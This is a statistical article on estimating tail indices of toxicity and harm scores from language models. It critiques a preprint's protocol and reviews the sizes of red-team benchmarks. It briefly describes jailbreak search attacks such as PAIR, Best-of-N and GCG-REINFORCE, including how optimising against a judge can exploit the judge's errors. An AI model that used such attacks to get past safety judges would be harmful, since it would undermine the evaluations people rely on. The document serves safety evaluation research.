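for small ε and some positive a. On the original scale, ξ = −1/a. Write L for the logit of S. L exceeds x when 1 − S is below 1/(1 + e^x), so

P(L > x) ≈ (1 + e^x)^(−a) ≈ e^(−ax)

for large x. This is an exponential tail with ξ = 0 and σ = 1/a, whatever the value of a. A constant factor in front of ε^a would make no difference. The information that ξ carried on the original scale has moved into σ.

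Two models can therefore have the same limiting ξ on the logit scale and very different tails. If a = 3 for one and a = 4 for the other, one in 1,000 of the first model's scores above 0.9 is also above 0.99, compared with one in 10,000 for the second. Their values of σ are 0.33 and 0.25. Telling these apart with 80% power takes about 380 exceedances per model if the evaluator fits both ξ and σ, or about 190 if the evaluator fixes ξ at 0. On the original scale, the tail indices are −0.33 and −0.25, and telling them apart with the same power takes about 1,140 exceedances per model.

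The limiting ξ on the logit scale is positive only if P(S > 1 − ε) falls more slowly than any power of ε, so that scores extremely close to 1 are unusually common, and negative only if the scores have an upper limit below 1. For most other scores, a difference in estimated ξ between models reflects the threshold. That difference may help with extrapolation a short way beyond the data, but it is weak evidence that one model's far tail is heavier. Comparing exceedance rates and σ is more informative.

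The logit also turns a power-law tail into an exponential one at low thresholds, where the ceiling has little effect. This happens because the logit of a score below about 0.1 is close to the score's logarithm, and taking logarithms makes a power-law tail exponential. A large ξ for toxicity probabilities and a ξ near zero for their logits can therefore both be accurate for the same outputs.

Rounding matters more after the logit transform. With scores saved to four decimals, 0.9999 has a logit of 9.2, and the next possible value, 1.0000, has an infinite logit. Saving the logits that the classifier computes before converting them to probabilities avoids this problem. Wadsworth and colleagues estimate a power transform together with the tail, so that uncertainty about the scale widens the final intervals. Their method requires positive data and adds a fourth parameter to a three-parameter model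 for maxima. For an evaluation, fixing the scale before looking at the scores is simpler, and it stops the evaluator from choosing the scale that gives the tail index the preferred sign.

### Several completions per prompt

Evaluators often sample a model many times on each prompt. Completions of the same prompt tend to be similar, so 100 exceedances from ten prompts provide less information about the tail index than 100 from 100 different prompts. The effective number of exceedances is the number of independent exceedances that would provide the same information.

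In large samples, the error in the estimate of ξ is approximately an average of k contributions, one from each exceedance. At ξ = 0, an excess y contributes z²/2 − 2z + 1, where z = y/σ. Suppose prompt i supplies mᵢ exceedances, and the contributions of any two exceedances from the same prompt have correlation r. The variance of the average then grows by a factor of 1 + (m̃ − 1)r, so

k_eff = k/(1 + (m̃ − 1)r), where m̃ = Σmᵢ²/Σmᵢ.

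If every prompt with any exceedances has the same number of them, m̃ is that number. Otherwise m̃ is larger than the plain average, because prompts with many exceedances count for more.

Sampling 25 completions for each of 1,200 prompts gives 30,000 outputs, of which 1,500 exceed a threshold at the 95th percentile. The table shows how many of these exceedances are effective under two assumed values of r. The values in brackets are the smallest difference in ξ that a comparison of two models sampled this way could detect at ξ = 0.

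| Where the 1,500 exceedances come from | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 prompts, one or two each | 1,442 (0.10) | 1,250 (0.11) |
| 150 prompts, 10 each | 789 (0.14) | 273 (0.24) |
| 60 prompts, 25 each | 441 (0.19) | 115 (0.37) |

The concentration of exceedances matters at least as much as the correlation r. Some concentration is likely, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording a harmful query can change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. r is harder to guess, and there seems to be no published estimate for toxicity scores. An evaluator can estimate it from the contributions in a first fit, but should not use the correlation between the raw scores instead, because the contributions give much more weight to the largest excesses.

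The sampling temperature, which sets how random a model's outputs are, probably changes r. Chouldechova and colleagues repeatedly sampled responses to 100 malicious prompts. As the temperature rose, the average success rate per attempt stayed mostly flat, except at the highest settings, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied. This would happen if most prompts nearly always fail or nearly always succeed at low temperatures, so that 25 completions of a prompt are little more informative than one.

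Sampling more completions per prompt brings diminishing returns. If 150 prompts supply all the exceedances and r = 0.5, the effective number of exceedances cannot exceed 150/0.5 = 300, however many completions the evaluator samples. With 30,000 different prompts and one completion each, all 1,500 exceedances would be independent.

### Tails over prompts and over completions

Pooling completions from many prompts mixes the variation in scores among completions of the same prompt with the variation between prompts, so the pooled scores can have a different tail index from the scores for any single prompt.

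Suppose each prompt's excesses are exponential, so ξ = 0, but the decay rate varies between prompts. If the rates among exceedances follow a Gamma distribution with shape 1/ξ and mean 1/σ for some positive ξ, the pooled excesses exactly follow a GPD with that ξ and scale σ. A Gamma shape of 2, for example, gives the pooled tail ξ = 0.5. This power law comes entirely from differences between prompts, so repeatedly sampling one prompt would never reveal it.

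The evaluator needs many prompts to estimate the pooled tail, but many completions of a single prompt to estimate that prompt's tail. These completions are independent once the prompt is fixed. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 completions per query, which would be plenty for a tail fit with a continuous score, but not with a judge that gives one of five grades.

The same distinction determines what to resample in a bootstrap. For the pooled tail, the evaluator should resample whole prompts, each with all its completions, and recompute the threshold and the fit every time. Resampling individual completions would treat them as independent and make the intervals too narrow, at less than a third of the correct width for the 60 prompts and r = 0.5 in the table. For the tail of one prompt, the evaluator should resample individual completions.

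Reworded prompts form clusters too. Angell and colleagues rewrote each of 309 queries 25 times, which gives 7,725 prompts but only 309 independent starting points. A bootstrap meant to generalize to new queries should resample those 309. When two models answer the same prompts, each bootstrap sample should use the same prompts for both. With shared prompts, the errors in the two models' estimates are usually positively correlated, and a correlation of 0.3 between two equally precise estimates reduces the number of exceedances needed to detect a difference by 30%.

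Keeping only the highest-scoring completion of each prompt also removes the dependence. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* describes the same practice for time series, where analysts originally kept only the peak of each cluster. In its simulations, ignoring the dependence between successive observations made estimates of extreme quantiles much too high. Completions of the same prompt have no order in time, so it is unclear whether they cause the same kind of error. If only the highest of 25 completions is kept, the resulting estimate also describes the worst of 25 attempts instead of a typical one.

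### Errors by the judge

A tail fit uses the highest-scoring outputs, which include those the judge has overrated most. Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful, and the judge flags 90% of the harmful outputs and 1% of the harmless ones. Only about 8% of the flagged outputs are then harmful, so the estimated tail index ξ would mostly reflect the judge's mistakes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a similar problem in practice. The researchers attacked four open-weight models with five methods, and people labeled 6,642 of the outputs that the StrongREJECT judge had scored above 0.5. They rated 1,437 of these (22%) as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

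These figures may overstate the errors in an ordinary toxicity evaluation. They come from adversarial attacks, which distort outputs in ways rarely found in judges' training data, and the sample was not drawn at random from all flagged outputs. The audit also labelled almost no outputs that the judge had passed as safe, so it does not measure how many harmful outputs the judge missed.

Judge errors do more damage when many outputs are sampled. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the audit, tries up to 10,000 variations of a query and keeps the output that a judge rates worst. If the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless outputs, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 attempts. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, a false alarm is almost certain.

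*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful. No single multiplier can correct a tail index ξ. The judge's errors leave ξ unchanged if precision is the same at every score above the threshold, but they make the tail look heavier if precision falls as scores rise. If scores are unbounded, a heavy-tailed error that is independent of the true severity can even determine the index, because the sum of two independent power-law variables has the larger of their indices.

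The safest correction is to have people check the exceedances, starting with the largest, which have the most influence on ξ. If people confirm 22% of the flagged outputs, 1,500 exceedances shrink to about 325, and it takes about 7,300 flagged outputs to end up with 1,570 confirmed ones. The checks establish only which outputs belong in the tail, so the size of each excess still comes from the judge's scores.

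Judges also distinguish between prompts better than between completions of the same prompt. In Landesberg's data, judge scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response the judge scored highest out of four achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought. These data cover the general quality of chat responses, so the figures may differ for harm. If the pattern holds, the tail over completions of one prompt is harder to measure than the tail over prompts, and errors that a judge repeats across a prompt's completions would also raise r.

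In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare the responses directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. However, comparisons only rank responses, without measuring the distances between them that a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) fit needs.

### Prompts chosen by selection or search

Every estimate of ξ describes a population of outputs defined by the choice of prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate has a clear meaning only relative to a stated distribution of attack goals, a criterion for success and a set of conditions, such as the attacker's resources. The rule for combining attempts also matters, because the success rate of one attempt differs from that of the best of many. A tail index depends on the same choices.

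Deliberately selecting prompts does little harm if the selection probabilities are known. An evaluator can oversample prompts likely to provoke toxic outputs, then weight each output by the inverse of its prompt's selection probability. Weighting reduces the effective number of exceedances to roughly (Σw)²/Σw², where the sums run over the exceedances. If half of 1,500 exceedances have weight 1 and half have weight 9, the effective number is about 915. If the selection probabilities are unknown, the estimate applies only to prompts selected in the same way.

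Automated attacks choose prompts by search. PAIR, for example, uses a second language model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly in response to the target model's answers. Each attempt depends on the earlier ones, so the attempts within a search are not independent draws from any fixed population. A search that improves in small steps and stops once it crosses the threshold would also produce mostly small excesses, which would make the tail look lighter than it is.

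The evaluator can keep the estimate interpretable by drawing attack goals at random from a stated list, giving every search the same budget, and recording one final score per goal. The goals are then the independent units, so 1,570 exceedances at the 95th percentile require 31,400 goals. The resulting ξ describes the worst output this attack finds with this budget.

Best-of-N without feedback between attempts is easier to interpret. If the scores for a goal are independent draws from one distribution, the 95th percentile of the best of 100 is the 99.95th percentile of single scores. Recording only the best of 100 reaches further into the tail and reduces threshold bias, but each recorded score requires 100 completions. The relation is less simple across many goals, because most of the highest scores come from the goals on which the model is weakest.

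The choice of judge matters more in a search than in ordinary sampling. One attack in the audit, GCG-REINFORCE, uses the judge's scores to decide how to change the prompt, so it can end up exploiting the judge's errors as well as the model's weaknesses. Scoring the final outputs with a different judge reduces the problem, unless both judges make the same errors.

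## A test on toxicity scores from four language models

In a June 2026 preprint, Zhou fits tail indices to the outputs of real language models and examines whether ξ adds anything to the mean and TVaR. If ξ rarely does, estimating it takes a lot of data for little benefit.

The study covers four open-weight models tuned to follow instructions: a three-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, and Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI and NVIDIA. Each model completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of unfinished sentences. Detoxify then scored the completions for toxicity. A fifth run used a perturbed version of the Qwen model.

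### The rules for a comparison

Zhou registered the rules in advance. A comparison of two models counts only if it meets five conditions:

1. The models have equivalent means. The whole bootstrap interval for the difference has to lie within 0.10 of zero.
2. They have equivalent TVaR at the 0.9 quantile, with a tolerance of 0.20.
3. Each model has enough exceedances, by default at least 500.
4. An Anderson–Darling test does not reject the GPD for either model.
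5. The estimates of ξ are stable, changing by less than 0.05 when the quantile level q moves up or down by 0.02.

The comparison then passes only if the 95% intervals for the two tail indices do not overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10.

The first two conditions restrict the study to relevant pairs, because a difference in ξ between models that already differ in their means might add nothing new. They are also demanding, because they treat two models as equivalent only if the data rule out a large difference; the lack of a significant difference is not enough. A pair can therefore fail because its TVaR estimates are noisy, even when they are close together.

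### The pilot

In the pilot of 2,000 prompts, with 100 exceedances per condition, the estimate of ξ was 0.69 for the unperturbed model and 0.97 for a perturbed version. If these estimates were accurate, the perturbation would have raised the share of exceedances more than 10σ above the threshold from about 5% to 9%. When Zhou repeated the comparison with 30,000 prompts, the gap between the estimates fell from 0.28 to 0.009.

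Smith's variance formula predicts this kind of error. With 100 exceedances, the standard errors of the two estimates are 0.17 and 0.20, and the standard error of their difference is

√(0.17² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.26.

The pilot gap was therefore about 1.1 standard errors. If the two tails had been identical, more than a quarter of such pilots would have shown a gap at least that large. For tails this heavy, 100 exceedances per model give 80% power only for differences of about 0.7 or more.

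All four conditions in the pilot passed the Anderson–Darling test, but that test doesn't measure how precisely ξ is estimated. The confidence intervals do, and they overlapped, so an evaluator would have had to ignore them to report the gap as a finding. The pilot therefore illustrates sampling error well, but it is a poor test of whether the full set of rules is necessary.

The larger run rules out a difference of 0.28 but not a small one. With 1,500 exceedances and ξ close to 1, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two models is about ±0.15, so the observed gap of 0.009 is consistent with a true effect of 0.10 from the perturbation.

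### Raw scores at 30,000 prompts

The raw toxicity probabilities gave estimates of ξ from 0.91 to 1.21 at the preregistered threshold, the 95th percentile. By the large-sample formula, the highest and lowest estimates differ by about four standard errors, so their confidence intervals do not overlap. On a naive reading, the models have extremely heavy tails, some much heavier than others.

But these scores have an upper limit, and its effect became obvious at the 99th percentile, where the estimate of ξ for Mistral-Nemo was −1.01 and the Anderson–Darling test rejected the fit (p = 0.002). On the logit scale, the same outputs gave an estimate of −0.18, and the test did not reject the fit (p = 0.25).

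Zhou prints three of the high-scoring Mistral-Nemo completions, all of which contain profanity. They are a violent line of dialogue (score 0.9956, logit about 5.4), a football fan's complaint about a bad season (0.9951, about 5.3) and a report of an argument between passengers (0.9978, about 6.1). The logit transform spreads out scores bunched near 1 so that a GPD can be fitted to them, but it doesn't make the classifier measure severity more accurately. The complaint and the reported argument are 0.8 apart on the logit scale, yet few readers would consider one more harmful than the other.

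Zhou acknowledges that the switch to logits was a response to the data. Changing the scale after seeing the scores normally raises the risk of a false positive, but here the change removed an apparent effect.

### One apparent success on the logit scale

After converting the scores to logits, Zhou compared all six pairs of unperturbed models at five quantile levels from 0.95 to 0.99. Only one of these 30 comparisons met the first four conditions and both criteria. In that comparison, at q = 0.97, Qwen's estimate was 0.008, 0.139 higher than Llama-3.1-8B's, and the intervals did not overlap.

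Zhou rejects this result under the stability condition and calls it threshold-fishing, which means trying several thresholds and reporting the one that gives a finding. People often do this unintentionally. The main evidence is a scan of Qwen's estimates from q = 0.70 to 0.985. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.168 across thresholds, which is larger than the gap, and the only positive estimate was 0.008.

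The scan is weaker evidence than it seems. Its median was −0.003 and its highest value was 0.008, so about half of the estimates lie within 0.011 of each other, and the large standard deviation must come from the estimates below the median. Chance cannot explain that spread, because a fit at q = 0.70 uses 9,000 exceedances and has a standard error of about 0.01. Most of the variation is probably threshold bias at the lower levels, where the fit includes the top 20% or 30% of scores, and a threshold that is too low at q = 0.75 is no reason to distrust an estimate at q = 0.97.

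According to Zhou, Qwen fails the stability check because its estimates at q = 0.95 and q = 0.99 both differ from the one at q = 0.97 by more than 0.05. But the study's table of logit fits gives −0.004 at q = 0.99, which differs from the estimate at q = 0.97 by 0.012. So only the estimate at q = 0.95 supports the rejection. One would also expect a shift between 0.95 and 0.97 and almost none between 0.97 and 0.99 if 0.97 were the first threshold high enough for the GPD.

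The gap of 0.139 is about 3.1 standard errors, which gives a p-value near 0.002. A Bonferroni correction for all 30 comparisons raises this to about 0.05, but that correction is too strict, because fits at neighbouring thresholds share most of their data and only five of the comparisons involved this pair. Correcting for five gives about 0.009, so chance is not an obvious explanation for the gap. The gap is still not a discovery, because ξ on the logit scale mainly describes the shape near the threshold, and a difference there may not extend to the far tail.

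### The final result

Zhou bases the verdict on q = 0.99, the only level at which the GPD passed the Anderson–Darling test for all four models. The logit-scale estimates ranged from −0.004 for Qwen to −0.179 for Mistral-Nemo, and no pair passed.

Only one of the six pairs, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, was comparable. In the three pairs that include Mistral-Nemo, the mean and TVaR of the original toxicity probabilities differed by factors of 2.3 to 2.8. Llama-3.2-3B had a mean equivalent to those of Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, and the estimated differences in TVaR were small, but the intervals for those differences extended beyond the tolerance. The estimates of ξ for Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.095, just below the required 0.10, and the intervals overlapped.

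The choice of tolerance hardly affects this outcome. Halving both tolerances leaves no comparable pairs. Doubling both adds the two pairs that include Llama-3.2-3B and another small model, and none of the resulting three pairs differs by more than 0.10.

The perturbed Qwen model did not pass either. Its estimate differed from the original's by 0.079 at q = 0.97 and by 0.036 at q = 0.98. These gaps are 1.7 and 0.6 standard errors, so they are compatible with both no effect and an effect above 0.10. Zhou treats the comparison as a check on the protocol rather than a separate test, which seems right since it covers only one model and one perturbation.

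### A second scorer

Zhou scored the same completions with a measure that has no ceiling, to see whether the problems were specific to Detoxify. A judge model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, assigned a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. The score is the average negative log-likelihood of the tokens, which is high when the judge gives them low probabilities. The table shows the fits at the 95th percentile.

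| Model | Mean score | TVaR | Estimate of ξ | 95% interval | Exceedances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.59 | 2.14 | −0.35 | −0.43 to −0.28 | 1,475 |
| Qwen, perturbed | 1.60 | 2.14 | −0.31 | −0.39 to −0.24 | 1,430 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.97 | 2.68 | −0.12 | −0.20 to 0.07 | 1,455 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 2.60 | 0.02 | −0.14 to 0.08 | 1,486 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 2.13 | 2.86 | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.18 | 1,417 |

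The estimates for Qwen and Mistral-Nemo differ by 0.48, and their intervals are far apart. The sample sizes are close to the 1,570 needed to detect a difference of 0.10, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. But the Anderson–Darling test rejected the GPD for every model at this threshold and at the 97th and 99th percentiles, with p-values of 0.02 or less.

The reason is that the tail is a mixture of different kinds of text, so it has no single shape. The highest-scoring completions include a piece of JavaScript in the middle of a newsletter, a leftover end-of-text marker, and a list of odd instructions about fonts, all unlike the ordinary completions and each other. Some of the intervals show signs of the same problem. For Llama-3.2-3B, the bootstrap interval is three times as wide as Smith's formula implies, probably because a few unusual completions change the fit from one resample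 to the next.

Nearly all pairs also failed the tests for equivalent means and TVaR. This may be partly because the judge is the same size as one of the models and comes from the same family. The Qwen completions had the lowest average score, as expected when a judge scores text much like its own. A more basic problem is that surprising text need not be harmful, so even a perfect GPD fit to these scores would have been weak evidence about severity. The results from the second scorer show that a tail fit can fail for reasons other than saturation, and that more exceedances do not help when the tail is a mixture.

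### Simulated pass rates

No real pair passed, so Zhou used simulation to check whether the two criteria can detect a true difference. In each trial, Zhou drew one model's excesses from a GPD with ξ = 0 and the other's from a GPD with ξ equal to the gap being tested, then applied both criteria. The simulation covered five gaps from 0 to 0.20 and six sample sizes from 200 to 3,000, with 80 trials for each combination.

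At most 4% of trials passed at any sample size when there was no true gap, and at most 9% passed when the gap was 0.05. At a true gap of 0.10, the pass rate levelled off near 46%, as expected when passing requires an estimated gap of at least 0.10. At a true gap of 0.15, 79% of trials passed with 1,000 exceedances per model and 90% with 1,500. At 0.20, 61% passed with 500 exceedances per model and 94% with 1,000.

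These pass rates may be slightly optimistic. For a gap of 0.15 and 1,000 exceedances, the simulated rate is 79%, nearly three standard errors above the rate of about 64% given by the large-sample formulas. One likely cause is that each interval came from only 80 bootstrap resamples, so just two fall beyond each end of a 95% interval. Intervals calculated this way tend to be too narrow, so they overlap less often.

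Zhou recommends planning for a true gap about 1.5 times the smallest one worth reporting. If the smallest is 0.10, the sample should be large enough to detect 0.15. For that gap, the two-sample bound gives 698 exceedances per model, and the pass rate in the simulation had just about reached 80% at 1,000. True gaps between 0.10 and 0.15 would still often go unreported.

The simulation also leaves out the other conditions. Its excesses follow a GPD exactly, so there is no misfit for the goodness-of-fit test to detect. It generates no scores below the threshold, so there are no means or TVaRs to compare. It also omits the stability condition, which turns out to matter.

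### The study by its own rules

At the 95th percentile, 30,000 prompts leave 1,500 exceedances, 70 fewer than the two-sample bound requires to detect a difference of 0.10. This first shortfall is trivial, since it lowers the power of an ordinary two-sample test only from 80% to 78%.

Only 300 exceedances per model remain at the 99th percentile, below the default minimum of 500, so the comparison behind the final verdict does not meet the study's third condition. The table shows how raising the threshold affects a comparison with 30,000 prompts per model and ξ near zero. The last column gives the chance that a true gap of 0.10 passes both criteria, calculated from the large-sample formulas.

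| q | Exceedances per model | Gap detectable with 80% power | Observed gap needed for non-overlap | Chance that a true gap of 0.10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1,500 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 49% |
| 0.96 | 1,200 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 37% |
| 0.97 | 900 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 26% |
| 0.98 | 600 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 0.99 | 300 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 6% |

At q = 0.99, two models' intervals separate only if their estimates differ by about 0.23. The gap of 0.139 that passed at q = 0.97 would have failed at this threshold, and so would any gap only slightly above the minimum of 0.10. Zhou cautions that the rule has about 46% power at a true gap of 0.10, but that figure comes from the largest simulated samples. With 300 exceedances, the power is closer to 6%. Reaching 1,570 exceedances at q = 0.99 would take 157,000 prompts per model.

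Choosing q = 0.99 because every goodness-of-fit test passed there adds to the problem. These tests are weakest where the sample is smallest, so a GPD can pass at the 99th percentile even if it fits no better there than at the 95th. The higher threshold may have improved the fit, but this selection rule also tends to favor the level with the least data. Zhou describes the choice as made after the fact and argues that the changes to the plan all made a positive result harder to obtain. Such changes guard against falsely claiming a difference, but they don't make the study's conclusion more reliable, because it reports finding no difference.

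The stability condition cannot be applied at q = 0.99, because raising q by 0.02 would require a threshold at q = 1.01. The preprint nevertheless reports that the condition is satisfied there. At best, the estimates at q = 0.99 passed a one-sided comparison with those at q = 0.97.

Second, the tolerance of 0.05 is close to the variation that chance alone produces. From the variance formula for nested thresholds, the difference between the estimates at q = 0.97 and q = 0.99 has a standard deviation of

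√(1/300 − 1/900) ≈ 0.047

when ξ is near zero. Even if the scores follow a GPD exactly, this difference exceeds 0.05 about 29% of the time. Adding the comparison between q = 0.95 and q = 0.97, where chance variation is only 0.021, brings the failure rate for one model to about 30%. If both models in a pair have to be stable, the condition rejects roughly half of all pairs with nothing wrong with them. Zhou calls the tolerance a heuristic without theoretical support. A better version would scale it to the standard deviation of the difference, which depends on the two exceedance counts.

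All of these problems remain in the second version of the preprint, dated 2 July 2026. They leave the result for the one comparable pair, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, inconclusive. At q = 0.99, the 95% interval for the difference in ξ between the two models runs from about −0.06 to 0.25, so the data are compatible both with identical tail indices and with a difference more than twice the smallest one the study would report.

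Zhou writes that the verdict should not be read as "no effect exists", but elsewhere says that the tail index returns "no signal worth keeping" in this setting. One pair with 300 exceedances is not enough evidence for the second claim. The preprint's warnings are better supported than its negative result. It documents a large gap that disappeared with more data, a saturated score that produced a meaningless index, and a second scorer whose tail did not follow a GPD at any threshold tested. Zhou also acknowledges that the protocol has not yet accepted a true difference in real data.

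### Other studies

As of early October 2026, no one seems to have replicated the study or replied to it directly. The closest earlier result that Zhou cites comes from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which found light-tailed errors in reward models, the systems that score outputs during training. Those scores had no upper limit, so they could not saturate. The logit estimates near or below zero agree with that finding, although toxicity and reward errors are different quantities.

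*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), another preprint from June 2026, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In it, 21 open-weight models each answered 10,000 factual questions, and judge models rated the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (fabrication) in steps of 0.5. Its main result is that 85 of the 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different tails, with non-overlapping 95% intervals.

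The tail measure in that study is not ξ, however. Wang borrows a law from earthquake research,

log₁₀ N(M ≥ m) = a − bm,

where N(M ≥ m) is the number of errors with severity m or more. This is an exponential tail, which fixes ξ at 0, and the slope b equals about 0.43/σ. A difference in b is therefore a difference in scale, which TVaR would normally reveal. It is also much easier to detect. In the paper's main example, DeepSeek-V3.2 has a slope of 0.655 and Ministral-14B one of 1.122, and about 55 exceedances per model would be enough to tell these apart with 80% power. The two preprints do not contradict each other, because Zhou asks what shape adds to the mean and TVaR, and Wang asks what scale adds to the error rate.

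Wang's count of 85 pairs also needs caution because it relies on three people's ratings of only 519 answers, about 35 from each of 15 models. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, not 210, and 35 answers per model are very few for separating 85 of those pairs. With the judge models' scores, the count is 31. It falls to 10 when each model must have at least 200 exceedances, which only nine models have.

The results also depend heavily on the threshold, which Wang chose separately for each model. With those thresholds, larger models had heavier tails, and the rank correlation between size and b was −0.56 among models that use all their parameters for every token. With a common threshold of 1.5, the correlation was +0.84. Wang interprets this reversal as a real difference between the upper tail and the rest of the distribution. That may be correct, but it is hard to check on a scale with eight positive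 levels.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026) estimates the probability of severe outputs by sampling through a series of rising thresholds, without fitting a tail index. Across ten open-weight and two frontier models, the estimated probabilities of extreme resource consumption varied substantially with both the model and the distribution of prompts. These estimates don't establish whether the models' tail indices also differ.

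## What common evaluation sets can support

Zhou's 30,000 prompts per model are far more than most red-team evaluations use. The best-known sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 520 prompts, and their judges usually return only pass or fail. Toxicity sets are larger and have continuous scores, but researchers often run only a small part of them.

### Red-team sets

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench, with 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions. An attack on a string succeeds if the model outputs exactly that string, and an attack on an instruction succeeds if the model makes any attempt to comply. Later papers report 520 instructions, some of which are near-duplicates. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues counted 24 instructions that ask how to make a bomb.

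*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 text only and 110 with an image. A classifier scores each attempt 1 for success and 0 for failure. Some studies use only part of the set. *StructTransform* (2025), for example, used 159 behaviours.

*JailbreakBench* (2024) is smaller still, with 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories, and it also reports attack success rates. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) notes that each behaviour has a benign counterpart, but the counterparts do not add to the harmful sample. Of the 100 harmful behaviours, only 55 are new, 18 come from AdvBench, and 27 come from HarmBench and a competition dataset that HarmBench absorbed.

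StrongREJECT, the set that Souly and colleagues built, has 313 prompts in six categories. Its judge model decides whether an answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2.

This gives nine possible scores in steps of 0.125. Four lie above 0.5, which is just enough to fit a discrete GPD and check the fit. The fine-tuned judge that Angell and colleagues used has only five possible scores. But the scores are likely to bunch at the top, because under the rubric printed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge must choose 5 when it is unsure between 4 and 5. The judge is also less accurate on harmful answers. Its average absolute difference from human ratings was 0.08 over all answers and 0.20 over those that people rated above zero.

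The largest of these sets belongs to MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which has a practice set and a confidential official set. Each has 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, such as violent crimes, privacy and defamation. A group of judge models labels every response as violating or not violating, so the score is binary here too. Ghosh and colleagues list a graded score as a possible improvement.

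Souly and colleagues describe Anthropic's red-team transcripts as 38,961 crowd-sourced interactions, recorded as whole conversations instead of single questions. Fitting a tail to them would require a continuous severity score for each conversation. The resulting ξ would describe only the 2022 models that took part, so estimating it for a newer model would require new conversations.

### Toxicity sets

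*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) sampled 25,000 web sentences from each of four toxicity ranges and used the first half of each as a prompt. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* gives the exact count as 99,442. The standard scorer is Perspective API, a commercial classifier whose score between 0 and 1 can be read as a probability of toxicity. Because the sampling overrepresents toxic sentences, a tail index estimated from the full set describes this balanced mixture, not ordinary web text.

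They also found 1,225 prompts for which each of five unmodified language models produced at least one completion scoring 0.9 or more. Researchers still use a challenging subset of about this size, which *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) lists as roughly 1,199 prompts. Because its prompts were selected by their worst completions, the subset is good for stress-testing, but its tail cannot be used to estimate the tail of the full set.

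Evaluators often take random samples to save computing time. *GLaM* (2021) used 10,000 prompts and *Whispering Experts* (2024) used 5,000, both with 25 completions per prompt. *Whispering Experts* also cites an earlier study that used 1,000 prompts. With 5,000 prompts and 25 completions each, the effective number of exceedances at the 95th percentile could range from 250 to 6,250, depending on how similar the completions of each prompt are.

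Some sets are larger than RealToxicityPrompts. ToxiGen has 274,000 machine-generated statements about 13 minority groups, and PolygloToxicityPrompts has 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, an average of 25,000 per language. But *Projecting Out the Malice* used only about 1,500 of the English prompts, and the top 5% of those would give about 75 exceedances.

### Sample size and detectable differences

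The table applies the earlier formulas to these sizes, assuming that ξ is near zero, the threshold is at the 95th percentile, and each prompt has one independent, continuously scored completion. The last column gives the smallest difference between two models that a test at the 5% level detects with 80% power.

| Set or sample | Standard score | N | k | Standard error of ξ | Detectable Δξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
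| JailbreakBench | Binary* | 100 | 5 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| StrongREJECT | Nine levels† | 313 | 16 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| HarmBench, text only | Binary* | 400 | 20 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| AdvBench instructions | Binary* | 520 | 26 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, small sample | Continuous | 1,000 | 50 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, challenging subset | Continuous | 1,199 | 60 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, medium sample | Continuous | 5,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
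| AILuminate, one set | Binary* | 12,000 | 600 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, all | Continuous | about 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.06 |

\* The figures do not apply to the standard scores, only to outputs rescored with a continuous measure.

† The figures assume a continuous score. With nine levels, the evaluator would need a discrete GPD, and the errors would be larger.

With 313 prompts, the smallest detectable difference is as large as the difference between an exponential tail and one so heavy that its mean is infinite. Even that is optimistic, because the formulas are unreliable with so few exceedances. Combining the four small red-team sets does not help much. Together they have 1,333 prompts before removing duplicates, which gives about 67 exceedances and a detectable difference of 0.49.

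Of the sets in the table, only the full RealToxicityPrompts is large enough to detect a difference of 0.10, and its scores have the ceiling that caused trouble in Zhou's study.

Moving the threshold to the 99th percentile leaves a fifth of the exceedances and makes every detectable difference 2.2 times as large. The detectable difference rises from 0.25 to 0.56 for 5,000 prompts, from 0.16 to 0.36 for 12,000, and from 0.06 to 0.13 for 100,000. StrongREJECT would have three exceedances left.

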